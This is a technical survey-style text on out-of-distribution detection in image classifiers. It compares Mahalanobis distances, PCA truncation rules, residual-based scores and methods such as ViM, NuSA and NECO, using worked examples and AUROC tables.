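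Detection became much easier when 1,000 of the ordinary entries had correlations of 0.5 with one another and the OOD entries had none. The correlations concentrate much of the ordinary variance in one direction and halve the variance in each of 999 others. OOD vectors have a variance of 1 in those 999 directions, so each direction adds 2 to the squared distance on average instead of 1. This raises the average squared distance from 2,000 to about 3,000, whereas the shift of 8 adds only 64. The Mahalanobis distance can therefore succeed despite a noisy estimate if unusual inputs lack many of the correlations found in ordinary ones.

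For the tests on real activations, Maciejewski and colleagues used a ResNet-101 of width 2,048 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 of width 1,664 trained on CIFAR-100. They compared four distances to the nearest class mean. One was the ordinary distance, another divided each entry's deviation by its standard deviation, and two used full covariance matrices, either shared or separate for each class. These are the AUROC values in percent:

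| Network and OOD inputs | Ordinary distance | Variances only | Shared covariance | Separate covariances | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, SVHN | 93.0 | 86.6 | 91.1 | 89.3 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 78.2 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| DenseNet-169, SVHN | 75.2 | 85.9 | 81.8 | 81.3 | 83.5 |
| DenseNet-169, CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 69.8 | 65.7 | 69.4 | 73.4 |

No method was best throughout, and with only one network per training set, small differences mean little. Still, the shared covariance did worst on near-OOD inputs for both networks, and estimation error does not explain this well. To measure instability, Maciejewski and colleagues compared the distances of training and test images from the same class. In the ResNet-101, the standardised gap between them was 40.1 with separate covariances and 8.8 with the shared one, about the same as the 8.9 for the ordinary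 distance, which uses no covariance matrix. Sharing the covariance matrix across classes removed most of the instability, yet the AUROC for near-OOD inputs was 7.7 points lower than with separate covariances.

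## Choosing how many dimensions to keep

A covariance matrix is much easier to estimate in 29 dimensions than in 512, so many detectors project activation vectors onto a few principal components before they fit a density. The cost is that deviations in the dropped directions no longer affect the score. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the mean $\bar h$ and the principal components of the training images' activation vectors.
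2. Put the first *k* components into the columns of a matrix $P_k$ and convert each activation vector to *k* coordinates, $t = P_k^{\top}(h-\bar h)$.
3. Fit a density to these coordinates.
4. Convert each new input with the same $\bar h$ and $P_k$, and use the negative logarithm of its density as the anomaly score.

With a single Gaussian, step 3 requires no further estimation, because PCA has already supplied the variances. Inputs then rank by the first *k* terms of the squared Mahalanobis distance:

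$$D_k^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

### Each added direction adds noise

If ordinary activations are Gaussian and the eigenvalues are accurate, each $z_i = t_i/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ is a standard Gaussian variable. Then $z_i^2$ has mean 1 and $z_i^4$ has mean 3, so the variance of $z_i^2$ is $3 - 1^2 = 2$. Since $D_k^2$ is the sum of *k* independent terms $z_i^2$, it has mean *k* and variance 2*k*. It follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* degrees of freedom, which Guillot and colleagues give for a known mean and covariance matrix.

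An unusual input can raise the terms in two ways. A shift of *s* standard deviations along one direction raises the average of that term from 1 to 1 + *s*². Extra variance of 50% raises it from 1 to 1.5. If $e_i$ is the average increase in direction *i*, the gap between OOD and ordinary inputs, in standard deviations of the ordinary scores, is

$$S(k) = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_k}{\sqrt{2k}}$$

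The denominator grows with every direction kept, whether or not the direction adds anything to the numerator.

A network of width 512 might receive two kinds of OOD input. The first is shifted by about 1.1 standard deviations in each of the first 10 directions, so the squared shifts sum to 12. The second looks ordinary in those 10 directions but has 50% more variance than normal in each of the remaining 502.

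| *k* | Gap for the shifted inputs | Gap for the inputs with excess variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12/√20 = 2.7 | 0 |
| 50 | 12/√100 = 1.2 | 20/√100 = 2.0 |
| 200 | 12/√400 = 0.60 | 95/√400 = 4.8 |
| 512 | 12/√1024 = 0.38 | 251/√1024 = 7.8 |

No single *k* is best for both kinds of input. With *k* = 10, the AUROC is about 90% for the shifted inputs and exactly 50% for the others. With *k* = 512, it is about 60% for the shifted inputs and nearly 100% for the others. With *k* = 50, it is roughly 78% and 88%, which is a compromise that doesn't detect either kind well.

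The formula also implies that adding a direction widens the gap only if its increase $e_i$ is more than about half the average increase in the directions already kept. For the shifted inputs at *k* = 10, that average is 1.2, so an eleventh direction would need an increase of more than about 0.6. Choosing *k* is difficult because checking this condition requires knowing what the OOD inputs look like. Low variance alone is not a good reason to drop a direction. In *Perturb and Correct* (2026), the 96 directions with the least variance gave a near-OOD AUROC of 81.8%, compared with 68.3% for the 96 with the most.

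Real activations are often not Gaussian, which makes the dilution worse. If large deviations are common enough that $z_i^4$ averages 9 instead of 3, each term has variance 8, and every gap in the table is half as wide.

### Three scores at three layers

Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, tested this procedure at several layers of three image networks. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they reported these dimensions:

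| Layer | Width | Rank | Components for 99.5% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 512 | 85 | 29 |
| Middle | 256 | 255 | 239 |
| Earliest | 512 | 478 | 463 |

Only the last layer is strongly compressed, and its 29 components are still about three times the nine that would remain after complete neural collapse.

Ndiour and colleagues fitted a separate Gaussian to each class in the reduced space because they found that classes do not share a covariance matrix. In a small network trained on four handwritten digits, one class varied widely along an axis where the others hardly varied. With 29 dimensions, each covariance matrix has only 435 distinct entries to estimate from CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images per class.

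They compared this reduced likelihood with Lee and colleagues' shared-covariance Mahalanobis distance at full width, and with the reconstruction error. These are the AUROC values in percent for the CIFAR-10 network:

| Layer | OOD inputs | Shared-covariance distance | Reduced likelihood | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | SVHN | 95.2 | 95.0 | 96.7 |
| Last | LSUN | 95.1 | 95.5 | 95.3 |
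| Middle | SVHN | 86.4 | 88.8 | 48.5 |
| Middle | LSUN | 72.5 | 86.0 | 65.2 |
| Earliest | SVHN | 94.6 | 94.5 | 77.2 |
| Earliest | LSUN | 98.8 | 99.4 | 95.3 |

The softmax baseline reached 93.4% for SVHN and 94.0% for LSUN, so all three scores did worse than it at the middle layer. At the last layer, where the reduction is greatest, the reduced likelihood and the full-width distance performed almost the same.

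The reduced likelihood did somewhat better on the other two networks. Across all the networks, layers and OOD collections, it beat the shared-covariance distance in 13 of 20 comparisons. At the last layer of a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, for example, its AUROC for SVHN was 81.1%, compared with 73.6% for the distance. But the two scores differ both in dimension and in whether the classes share a covariance matrix, so the experiment does not show that the difference in dimension caused the gain. The experiment also used shrunken LSUN images, a kind that later benchmarks dropped.

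The reconstruction error scored 48.5% at the middle layer, which means that SVHN digits tended to lie slightly closer to the CIFAR-10 subspace than CIFAR-10 images did. A plausible reason is that keeping 99.5% of the variance there leaves only 17 of 256 directions for the residual, compared with 483 of 512 at the last layer, where the same score reached 96.7%. Ndiour and colleagues instead suspect that activations in earlier layers lie on curved surfaces. Kernel PCA, a version of the method that can fit such surfaces, did raise the score from 48.5% to 92.4%.

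They chose how much variance to keep with a coarse search, using Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, as an auxiliary OOD set. They picked the setting that best separated CIFAR-10 from Tiny ImageNet, then tested it on SVHN and LSUN. The network never trained on the auxiliary images. With only a fifth of the training data, the AUROC usually fell by less than one point, though in a few cases it fell by more than five.

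The follow-up paper, *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2022), drops the density and uses the reconstruction error alone, with a separate subspace for each class in the OOD tests. Its OOD results repeat values from 2020, including the 48.5%. Its new results are for factory inspection. The researchers took activations from one layer of an EfficientNet-B5 trained on ImageNet, fitted a single PCA to images of flawless products, and flagged images with a large reconstruction error. On MVTec, which covers 15 kinds of product and material, the method's average AUROC was 98.4%, slightly below the 99.1% of PatchCore, which searches a stored bank of activations. On magnetic tiles, it scored 99.2% and PatchCore scored 97.9%. Scoring an image takes only a few matrix products, so the method runs quickly on an ordinary processor.

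### Six rules and one spectrum

Most detectors choose *k* by a rule that looks only at ordinary data. We can compare the rules on the invented spectrum from earlier, which has nine eigenvalues of 10, twenty of 1 and 483 of 0.001:

| Rule | Assumption | *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 95%, 99.5% or 99.9% of the variance | Directions with little variance are unimportant | 24, 29 or 402 |
| Keep one fewer than the number of classes | Neural collapse is complete | 9 |
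| Cut at the largest gap in the spectrum | A clear break separates signal from noise | 9 by difference, 29 by ratio |
| Cut at a random-matrix noise threshold | All noise directions have the same variance | 29 |
| Maximise the likelihood of held-out ordinary data | The best fit makes the best detector | 512, or 29 after a correction |
| Maximise the AUROC on auxiliary OOD data | Future OOD inputs resemble the auxiliary ones | Depends on the auxiliary data |

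The most common rule is to keep enough dimensions to explain a chosen **share of the variance**, and the choice of share is subjective. *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks using Distance to Modelled Embedding* (2021) tries shares from 90% to 100% and uses 99% for its main comparisons. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) drops only directions with almost no variance, so that the covariance matrix can be inverted.

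A less obvious flaw of the 95% rule is that, when PCA pools all the classes, the detector leaves out more of the variation within classes as the network separates them better. If the class means in the invented spectrum moved twice as far apart, the nine largest eigenvalues would rise from 10 to about 40. The rule would then keep 11 components instead of 24, although the scatter within each class had not changed.

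Even so, truncation by variance often helps. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) applied it to VGG-13 networks trained on four image collections, tuning their settings without any OOD data. The projection improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 paired comparisons and worsened it in 14. Even with this improvement, the distance was not among the statistically indistinguishable best detectors in any case they tested.

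**Number of classes.** Keeping *C* − 1 directions, where *C* is the number of classes, retains what the final layer needs to tell the classes apart. For a ten-class network this rule keeps nine directions, but Uematsu and colleagues got the best detection from 200 to 400. For a two-class network it keeps only one. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse problem in networks trained on only one kind of image. Training compresses the activations into the directions that separate the classes and suppresses those that would reveal a different kind of image. A detector that keeps only the class directions discards any remaining trace of the difference.

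**Spectral gap.** On a linear plot of the invented spectrum, the largest drop is from 10 to 1, after nine components. On a logarithmic plot, it is from 1 to 0.001, after 29 components. Real spectra may have no clear gap on either scale, as Ansuini and colleagues found for the last hidden layer of VGG-16.

**Noise threshold.** This rule keeps only the components whose variance is above the upper edge of the noise, the cutoff that Gavish and colleagues use. For noise of variance σ², layer width $d$ and $n$ training vectors, the edge is $\sigma^2(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$. It comes from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, a random-matrix result that *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) uses to model the bulk of a hidden layer's spectrum. Unlike a fixed variance share, the threshold adjusts for sample size. With σ² = 0.001 and width 512, the edge is 0.0012 for 50,000 training vectors and 0.0037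 for 600, and both cutoffs keep 29 components.

The threshold depends on the noise having equal variance in every direction, which may not be true of a real layer. Suppose the eigenvalues fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and we take the median eigenvalue as the noise level. With 50,000 vectors, the rule keeps about 211 components, but the eigenvalues decline smoothly past the 211th, so the cutoff reflects only our choice of noise level. Even after the eigenvalues are corrected, the estimated eigenvectors still point in slightly wrong directions, as *Optimal Recovery of Precision Matrix for Mahalanobis Distance* (2019) points out.

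With 50,000 vectors of width 512, even the estimates of the smallest variances are accurate to within about 20%, so estimation error gives little reason to drop the directions below the threshold.

### Likelihoods at different k are not comparable

Choosing the *k* with the highest average log-likelihood on held-out ordinary activation vectors does not work directly, because densities fitted with different *k* have different units. A density in nine dimensions is probability per unit of nine-dimensional volume, so its values can't be compared with those of a density in 29 dimensions.

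For a Gaussian, adding a direction with variance λ changes the average log density by

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\lambda)$$

This is positive whenever λ is below about 0.059, so every direction with less variance than that raises the likelihood, even if it is useless for detection. But the cutoff of 0.059 depends on the units of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 100 changes nothing about the data, yet it reverses the choice for the invented spectrum:

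| *k* | Average log density | After multiplying the activations by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −23 | −65 |
| 29 | −52 | −185 |
| 512 | 931 | −1,426 |

The remedy is to give the discarded directions a density too, so that every candidate describes all 512 dimensions. Probabilistic PCA does this with one shared variance $\sigma_k^2$, the average of the discarded eigenvalues. With *r* for the residual,

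$$\log p_k(h) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i}+\log\lambda_i\right) + \frac{\lVert r\rVert^2}{\sigma_k^2} + (d-k)\log\sigma_k^2 + d\log 2\pi\right]$$

Changing the units now shifts the score by the same amount for every *k*. In the invented spectrum, *k* = 29 scores better than *k* = 9 by about 863. It would score the same as *k* = 512 if we knew the true variances, and it should score better on held-out data because it has fewer numbers to estimate.

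Squared Mahalanobis distances have a similar problem. A squared distance of 60 is one standard deviation above average at *k* = 50 but about four above at *k* = 29. If the activations are Gaussian, subtracting *k* and dividing by √(2*k*) makes the squared distances comparable across values of *k*. Guillot and colleagues describe a cruder correction for estimated covariances, which multiplies all the squared distances by a constant so that their median matches the chi-squared median. This correction assumes that the real distribution is a rescaled chi-squared distribution.

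The number of dimensions that best describes ordinary data may not give the best detector, even when likelihoods are compared fairly. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) discusses generative image models that assign higher likelihoods to some OOD images than to their own training data. A Gaussian in 512 dimensions shows how this can happen. Its density is highest at the mean, but ordinary vectors have squared distances from the mean of about 512, with a standard deviation of 32. An input at the mean has a squared distance of 0, which is 16 standard deviations below the typical value, yet it gets the lowest possible anomaly score. The paper proposes testing whether the likelihood is typical instead of whether it is low. This fixed many of the failures, although results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models.

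### Auxiliary data can mislead

Of the six rules, only tuning on auxiliary OOD data measures detection directly. It works if the auxiliary inputs deviate in the same directions as future OOD inputs. In the example with two kinds of OOD input, someone who tuned on the shifted inputs would choose *k* = 10 and miss the excess variance completely.

Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, found an extreme case with Lee and colleagues' multi-layer detector, which uses OOD examples to set each layer's weight. On a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC for Places365, a collection of scene photographs, was 99% when the weights were fitted on other Places365 images but 3% when they were fitted on SVHN. At 3%, the detector ranked nearly every pair of CIFAR-100 and Places365 images in the wrong order.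 Fitting a weight for each of many layers leaves far more room for such errors than picking a single *k*, so Ndiour and colleagues' use of Tiny ImageNet was less risky. But Tiny ImageNet consists of photographs, so success with it is weak evidence of success with X-rays or random noise.

### Reducing the features of large pretrained models

A model trained on a large, varied collection of images may need only part of its activation space for any one task. In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (October 2026) use this idea to adapt such models without further training. They fit Lee and colleagues' detector to the new task's training images but keep only the largest eigenvalues of the within-class covariance matrix. They also predict the class whose mean is nearest.

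A fixed rule sets *k*, the number of eigenvalues to keep. It starts with the smallest *k* that keeps 95% of the within-class variance. If the last eigenvalue kept is less than 1% of the largest, the spectrum has a thin tail, and the rule raises the share of variance to 99%. Bolluyt and Comaniciu call the method tuning-free because these three percentages stay the same for every task, although someone still had to choose them.

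They tested three CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and MIDOG, a collection of microscope images of breast tumours. The reduced distance had a higher AUROC than both the full Mahalanobis distance and ordinary distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. Compared with the full Mahalanobis distance, it raised AUROC on ImageNet by 1.7 to 3.1 points for near OOD and by 4.9 to 7.8 points for far OOD, but by no more than about one point on the other three datasets.

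A likely cause of the gain on ImageNet is the dilution described above, possibly worsened by activations that are not Gaussian. Bolluyt and Comaniciu similarly argue that the full distance magnifies noise in directions the task does not use. Better estimates are a less likely cause, because with 1.28 million training images and a width of at most 768, the estimated eigenvalues should already be within about 5% of the true ones. The best number of dimensions may differ for other models, since Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found that the performance of Mahalanobis detectors varies greatly with a model's pretraining and fine-tuning.

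Using within-class variance avoids the problem of far-apart class means, but it can discard directions that separate the classes. If two classes differ only along one axis, and each has little scatter along that axis but a lot along a second, keeping the direction with the most within-class variance would discard the only axis that separates them. This evidently did not happen much in the experiments. On the three MIDOG classes, ReMaD classified 81% to 84% of images correctly, compared with only 22% to 31% for matching images to captions, which used no training images.

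### Taking the directions from the weights

All the methods so far find their directions in the activations. Uematsu and colleagues instead found them in the weights of the next layer, keeping the input directions that the layer amplifies most.

Capelli and colleagues do this at many layers at once. They write each layer as a matrix *A* that multiplies the activation vector, with an extra entry of 1 added to the vector to account for the offsets. They use a singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the *k* input directions that *A* stretches most. Projecting the input onto these directions best approximates the layer's output, on average, for random inputs with mean zero and equal variance in every direction.

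Trained activations are not like that. In the cloud of four points from the first section, the variance is 9 along the rising diagonal and 1 along the falling one. Suppose the next layer leaves the rising diagonal unchanged and doubles lengths along the falling one. The SVD keeps the falling diagonal because the layer stretches it more. But the output's variance is 9 along the rising diagonal and 2² × 1 = 4 along the falling one, so the projection discards the direction in which the output varies more.

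After the projection, Capelli and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture to each layer's reduced vectors and record how often each class appears in each cluster. They use these frequencies to estimate a new image's class probabilities at every layer. Placed side by side, the lists of probabilities form a map of how the image moves through the network. The confidence score is the cosine similarity between this map and the average map of confidently and correctly classified training images from the predicted class. Using labels but no OOD data, they choose the *k* and number of clusters that most often place the true class among a layer's top three.

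On a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, the maps had an AUROC of 85% for Places365 and 81% for SVHN, close to the softmax baseline's 84% and 82%. On a vision transformer, they had 88% and 90%, compared with the baseline's 84% and 90%. A single-layer Mahalanobis detector reached 97% for Places365 on the transformer but only 45% for SVHN on the VGG-16. The maps' scores varied less across these tests, though they were not usually the best. Typicality maps, a related method that an overlapping group of researchers published in August 2026, also take their directions from an SVD of the weights.

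The simplest place to get the directions is the final layer's weights. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies an SVD to these weights and keeps the leading directions. This requires no training data, which is useful when a company releases a model but not its data. The weight matrix has one column per class and so supplies at most *C* directions, which gives the method some of the weaknesses of the class-count rule. Zongur (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out of Distribution Detection*, found that methods that reshape activations detect near-OOD inputs better when they use only the directions that are decisive for the final layer.

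### Memory

Reducing the dimension also saves memory, but how much depends on the detector. A nearest-neighbour detector has to store its training vectors. At four bytes per number, ImageNet's 1.28 million vectors of width 2,048 take

$$1{,}280{,}000 \times 2{,}048 \times 4 \approx 10.5 \text{ billion bytes}$$

or 10.5 GB. Keeping 256 dimensions reduces this to 1.3 GB, and the projection matrix adds only 2 MB.

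A Gaussian detector stores means and covariance matrices. A covariance matrix shared by all classes takes 17 MB at width 2,048, so memory is no reason to reduce the dimension. ReMaD needs 2 to 6 MB per task, which makes it practical to use one large model for many tasks. Separate covariance matrices for 1,000 classes, however, take about 17 GB at full width. Reducing to 256 dimensions cuts this to 0.26 GB, because the size of each matrix grows with the square of the dimension.

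Storing fewer vectors can save more space than reducing their dimensions. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet test, OOD detection worked as well with a random 1% of the training vectors as with the full set. With all its dimensions kept, that sample takes about 105 MB, less than a tenth of the space needed for the full set at 256 dimensions.

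## Using the directions that the projection discards

A detector that keeps only the first *k* principal components can miss an unusual input, because that input can have the same *k* coordinates as an ordinary one.

For example, a network of width 3 with two classes might have eight training images, with activation vectors (±3, ±0.5, ±0.1) in every combination of signs. The first entry is 3 for one class and −3 for the other. The mean is zero and the entries are uncorrelated, so the principal components are the three axes, with variances of 9, 0.25 and 0.01. The first component accounts for 97% of the variance, and a detector with *k* = 1 keeps only the first entry.

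Suppose a new input has the activation vector (3, 0.1, 0.5). Its third entry is five times larger than in any training image, but its projection is 3, as it is for half of the training images. The vector (3, 40, −70) also projects to 3. No density over the first entry can separate these two vectors from those of ordinary inputs, however well we fit it.

The final layer similarly ignores the directions in its null space, those *z* with $W^{\top}z = 0$, so moving along them changes no logit. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (Cook, Zare and Gader, 2020) illustrates the problem with an image covered in null-space noise. A person would immediately reject the image, but the network's output is the same as for the clean original.

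### Nine components classify and 503 detect

Kamoi and Kobayashi tested how much the low-variance directions contribute to detection. They used a ResNet of width 512 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN digits as OOD inputs. First they fitted a linear classifier to the principal components of the activations. Its accuracy was 94.1% with all 512 components and also with only the first nine. With components 10 to 512, its accuracy was 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

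They then computed Mahalanobis distances from subsets of the components, adding up $t_i^2/\lambda_i$ only for the components in the subset. These are the AUROC values in percent:

| Components | Distance from the nearest class mean | Distance from the overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.92 | 93.92 |
| 1 to 9 | 88.09 | not reported |
| 10 to 512 | 94.05 | 93.94 |

The 503 components that are nearly useless for classification detected SVHN as well as the full set did. Ordinary distance from the mean, which gives low-variance directions little weight, reached 89.33%.

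The 94.1% accuracy and the 88.09% AUROC come from different sets of nine components. For the distance from the nearest class mean, Kamoi and Kobayashi subtracted the class means before applying PCA, so the first nine components are the directions in which activations vary most within classes. These components hold about 70% of the variance, and the number nine was chosen arbitrarily. Kamoi and Kobayashi did not subtract class means in the classification test, so the matching detection result is the one for the distance from the overall mean, where components 10 to 512 reached 93.94%.

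If the Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence use different information, combining them should improve detection. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this by combining their single-Gaussian Mahalanobis detector with ODIN, the refined softmax score of Liang and colleagues. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, with Tiny ImageNet as an unseen type of OOD input, the AUROC was 68.2% for ODIN, 74.1% for the Mahalanobis detector and 86.3% for the combination.

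The experiment with subsets of components covers one network and one pair of datasets. Street numbers look very different from CIFAR-10 photographs, so the result is weak evidence about near-OOD inputs, and a gap of 0.13 points is too small to show that the first nine components harm detection. However, Mertens (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, found a similar result in anomaly detection. The paper fits a Gaussian to the activations that ImageNet networks produce for normal images. The components with little variance were crucial for recognising anomalies, and a Gaussian fitted to only the most relevant of these worked about as well as the full one.

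### Why unused directions carry information

Training adjusts activations only in directions that affect the loss. With softmax probabilities *p* and a label vector *y* that has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the activation vector is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = W(p-y)$$

The gradient is a weighted sum of the columns of *W*, so it has no component in the null space. The entries of *p* − *y* sum to zero, so the gradient also has no component along any direction that raises every logit equally.

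Zongur argues that training pulls all activations, including those of OOD inputs, towards the directions that separate the known classes, which makes OOD inputs harder to tell apart from in-distribution ones along those directions. In the ignored directions, the network behaves more like one with random weights, and random networks preserve enough information about their inputs to support other tasks. This is plausible, but training still affects the ignored directions somewhat. All directions share the weights of earlier layers, so an update that changes the activations along one direction also changes them along others, and weight decay shrinks all the weights.

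Neural collapse can also shrink the useful signal in the residual. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that some detectors miss simple geometric patterns because variance is concentrated in a few directions. How well a detector picks up the remaining signal depends on how it scales the residual.

### The length of the residual

The simplest score is the length of the residual:

$$\lVert r\rVert = \lVert (I - P_kP_k^{\top})(h-\bar h)\rVert$$

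Wang and colleagues use this score but subtract the point $o = -(W^{\top})^{\dagger}b$ instead of the mean. This point absorbs the offsets of the final layer, so the logits become $W^{\top}(h-o)$.

They tested it on BiT, a large ResNet variant trained on ImageNet, with four OOD collections. Textures contains close-ups of surfaces, and iNaturalist contains photographs of species. ImageNet-O consists of images selected because they fool detectors. OpenImage-O, which Wang and colleagues assembled, has 17,632 varied photographs that people checked one by one. These are the AUROC values in percent:

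| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.2 | 79.8 | 87.9 | 57.1 | 77.3 |
| Energy (from the logits) | 84.8 | 81.1 | 84.5 | 63.6 | 78.5 |
| Residual length | 80.6 | 97.7 | 76.8 | 81.6 | 84.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83.1 | 97.3 | 85.7 | 80.4 | 86.6 |
| ViM | 91.5 | 98.9 | 89.3 | 83.9 | 90.9 |

The residual detects textures very well but does worse than softmax confidence on iNaturalist. It measures only an input's distance from the principal subspace, so it misses an unfamiliar plant whose activation vector lies close to the subspace but between the known classes. On a harder pair of datasets, it can do worse than chance. Ben Ammar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 46.0% for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, compared with 75.4% for the softmax baseline.

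### ViM turns the residual into an extra logit

The last row of the table belongs to virtual-logit matching (ViM), which combines the residual with the logits. It treats "none of the known classes" as an additional class with the logit

$$l_0 = \alpha\lVert r\rVert$$

The anomaly score is the softmax probability of this class, so it rises with the residual and falls as the real logits grow. The constant α puts the new logit on the same scale as the others:

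$$\alpha = \frac{\text{average largest logit of the training images}}{\text{average residual length of the training images}}$$

If the training images have an average largest logit of 12 and an average residual length of 4, then α = 12/4 = 3. Without this scaling, a short residual could have little effect beside much larger logits. Multiplying or dividing α by various factors helped on some OOD collections and hurt on others, and the unmodified value worked best overall.

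A softmax probability *v* can be converted with the increasing function −log(1/*v* − 1) without changing the ranking. For ViM this gives

$$\alpha\lVert r\rVert - \log\sum_{c=1}^{C}e^{l_c}$$

The second term is the energy score from the table, so ViM amounts to a weighted sum of the second and third rows.

Wang and colleagues set *k* to 1,000 if the width exceeds 1,500 and to 512 otherwise. For BiT, with a width of 2,048, this leaves more than half of the directions for the residual. They also suggest any value between one third and two thirds of the width for networks with more classes than activation entries. They found that detection changed little over a wide range of *k*.

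ViM gained least where the residual was least informative. The average residual length was 4.7 for iNaturalist and 8.2 for Textures, and iNaturalist was the only collection on which ViM was not the best of the nine methods compared. ViM's advantage nearly disappeared on a vision transformer, where its average AUROC was 96.2% and the Mahalanobis distance's was 96.0%.

ViM has a more serious weakness on near-OOD inputs. In Zongur's comparison on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, ViM had a higher AUROC than the softmax baseline for far OOD (92.7% compared with 85.2%) but a lower one for near OOD (72.1% compared with 76.0%). When the residual carries little signal, it adds noise to the logits.

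### Directions that the final layer ignores

Instead of discarding low-variance directions and then examining them, a detector can examine the directions that the final layer does not use. Null space analysis (NuSA), the method of Cook and colleagues, uses the share of the activation vector's length that lies outside the null space:

$$\text{NuSA}(h) = \frac{\lVert P_W h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

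Here $P_W$ projects onto the column space of *W*, and a low ratio marks an outlier. The original method also adds this ratio, summed over the fully connected layers, to the training loss. The printed sign is puzzling because minimising the ratio would make the training images look more like outliers.

Cook and colleagues tested NuSA on a small network that took 64 activations from a Wide-ResNet as input. They treated five CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other five as outliers, and averaged the results over all 252 ways of choosing the known classes. NuSA beat several standard outlier detectors but not nearest neighbours or the local outlier factor.

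Later papers apply the ratio to networks trained in the usual way, with very uneven results. Ben Ammar and colleagues report an AUROC of 95.8% for a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but only 44.6%, which is worse than chance, for a ResNet-50 with ImageNet against iNaturalist. The method also requires a null space. A vision transformer of width 768 with 1,000 classes usually has none, in which case the ratio is 1 for every input.

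Zongur avoids this problem by including directions that the layer uses only a little. A singular value decomposition of the final layer's weights orders the directions by their effect on the logits. An activation vector's components along the first *k* directions form its decisive part, and the rest form its insignificant part. *k* is chosen to make the average lengths of the two parts as equal as possible over the training images.

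For the insignificant part, the detector computes the cosine similarity between the new input and a random tenth of the training images, then averages the *N* highest values to get *s*. The score −log(1 − *s*) is higher for more ordinary inputs. These are the AUROC values in percent when the same score uses different sets of directions:

| Directions | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8 | 87.8 |
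| Insignificant directions of the weights | 67.5 | 92.7 |
| Null space of the weights | 66.4 | 92.2 |
| PCA residual | 64.1 | 71.6 |
| PCA residual plus the equal-logit direction | 65.7 | 90.6 |

The last two rows differ by only one direction, which raises all logits equally. It has no effect on the softmax probabilities, but in this ResNet-50 it overlaps strongly with the direction of greatest variance, so PCA keeps it and leaves it out of the residual. Moving it into the residual raised the far-OOD AUROC by 19 points. Activations can therefore vary a lot along a direction that is useless for classification, and PCA cannot identify such directions.

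Every subset in the table was worse than the full activation vector for near OOD. Zongur therefore raises this score to a power, chosen by a search on validation data, and multiplies it by a second score from the decisive part. The second score comes from the logits after SCALE, an existing method, has amplified the activations. The combination reached 84.2% for near OOD and 97.0% for far OOD, compared with 81.4% and 96.5% for SCALE alone.

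### NECO and the claim of perpendicular OOD inputs

NECO, the detector of Ben Ammar and colleagues, measures the share of an activation vector's length that lies inside the principal subspace:

$$\text{NECO}(h) = \frac{\lVert P_k^{\top}h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

A low value marks an OOD input. By Pythagoras' theorem, the square of this ratio is $1 - \lVert r\rVert^2/\lVert h\rVert^2$, where *r* is here the part of *h* outside the subspace. NECO is thus a residual score normalized by the length of the whole vector.

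It rests on a proposed fifth property of neural collapse, which says that the mean OOD activation vector becomes perpendicular to every class mean:

$$\frac{\langle\mu_c,\ \mu_{\text{OOD}}\rangle}{\lVert\mu_c\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\text{OOD}}\rVert} \to 0 \quad\text{for every class } c$$

Ben Ammar and colleagues tracked this quantity while training a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and SVHN as OOD data. It fell to low values in both models and was lower in the transformer. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) gives formal support for this finding and analyses how weight decay and the length of the activation vectors contribute.

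Their theorem states that if the activations satisfy variability collapse, equal spacing and this fifth property, then the mean OOD vector has a NECO score of zero for some *k*. The proof relies on a lemma that perpendicular vectors stay perpendicular after projection onto principal components. The lemma is false when the projection drops directions. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) are perpendicular, but both project to 1 on the first axis. The theorem still holds without the lemma, because under complete collapse the principal subspace lies in the span of the class means, so a vector perpendicular to all of them projects to zero.

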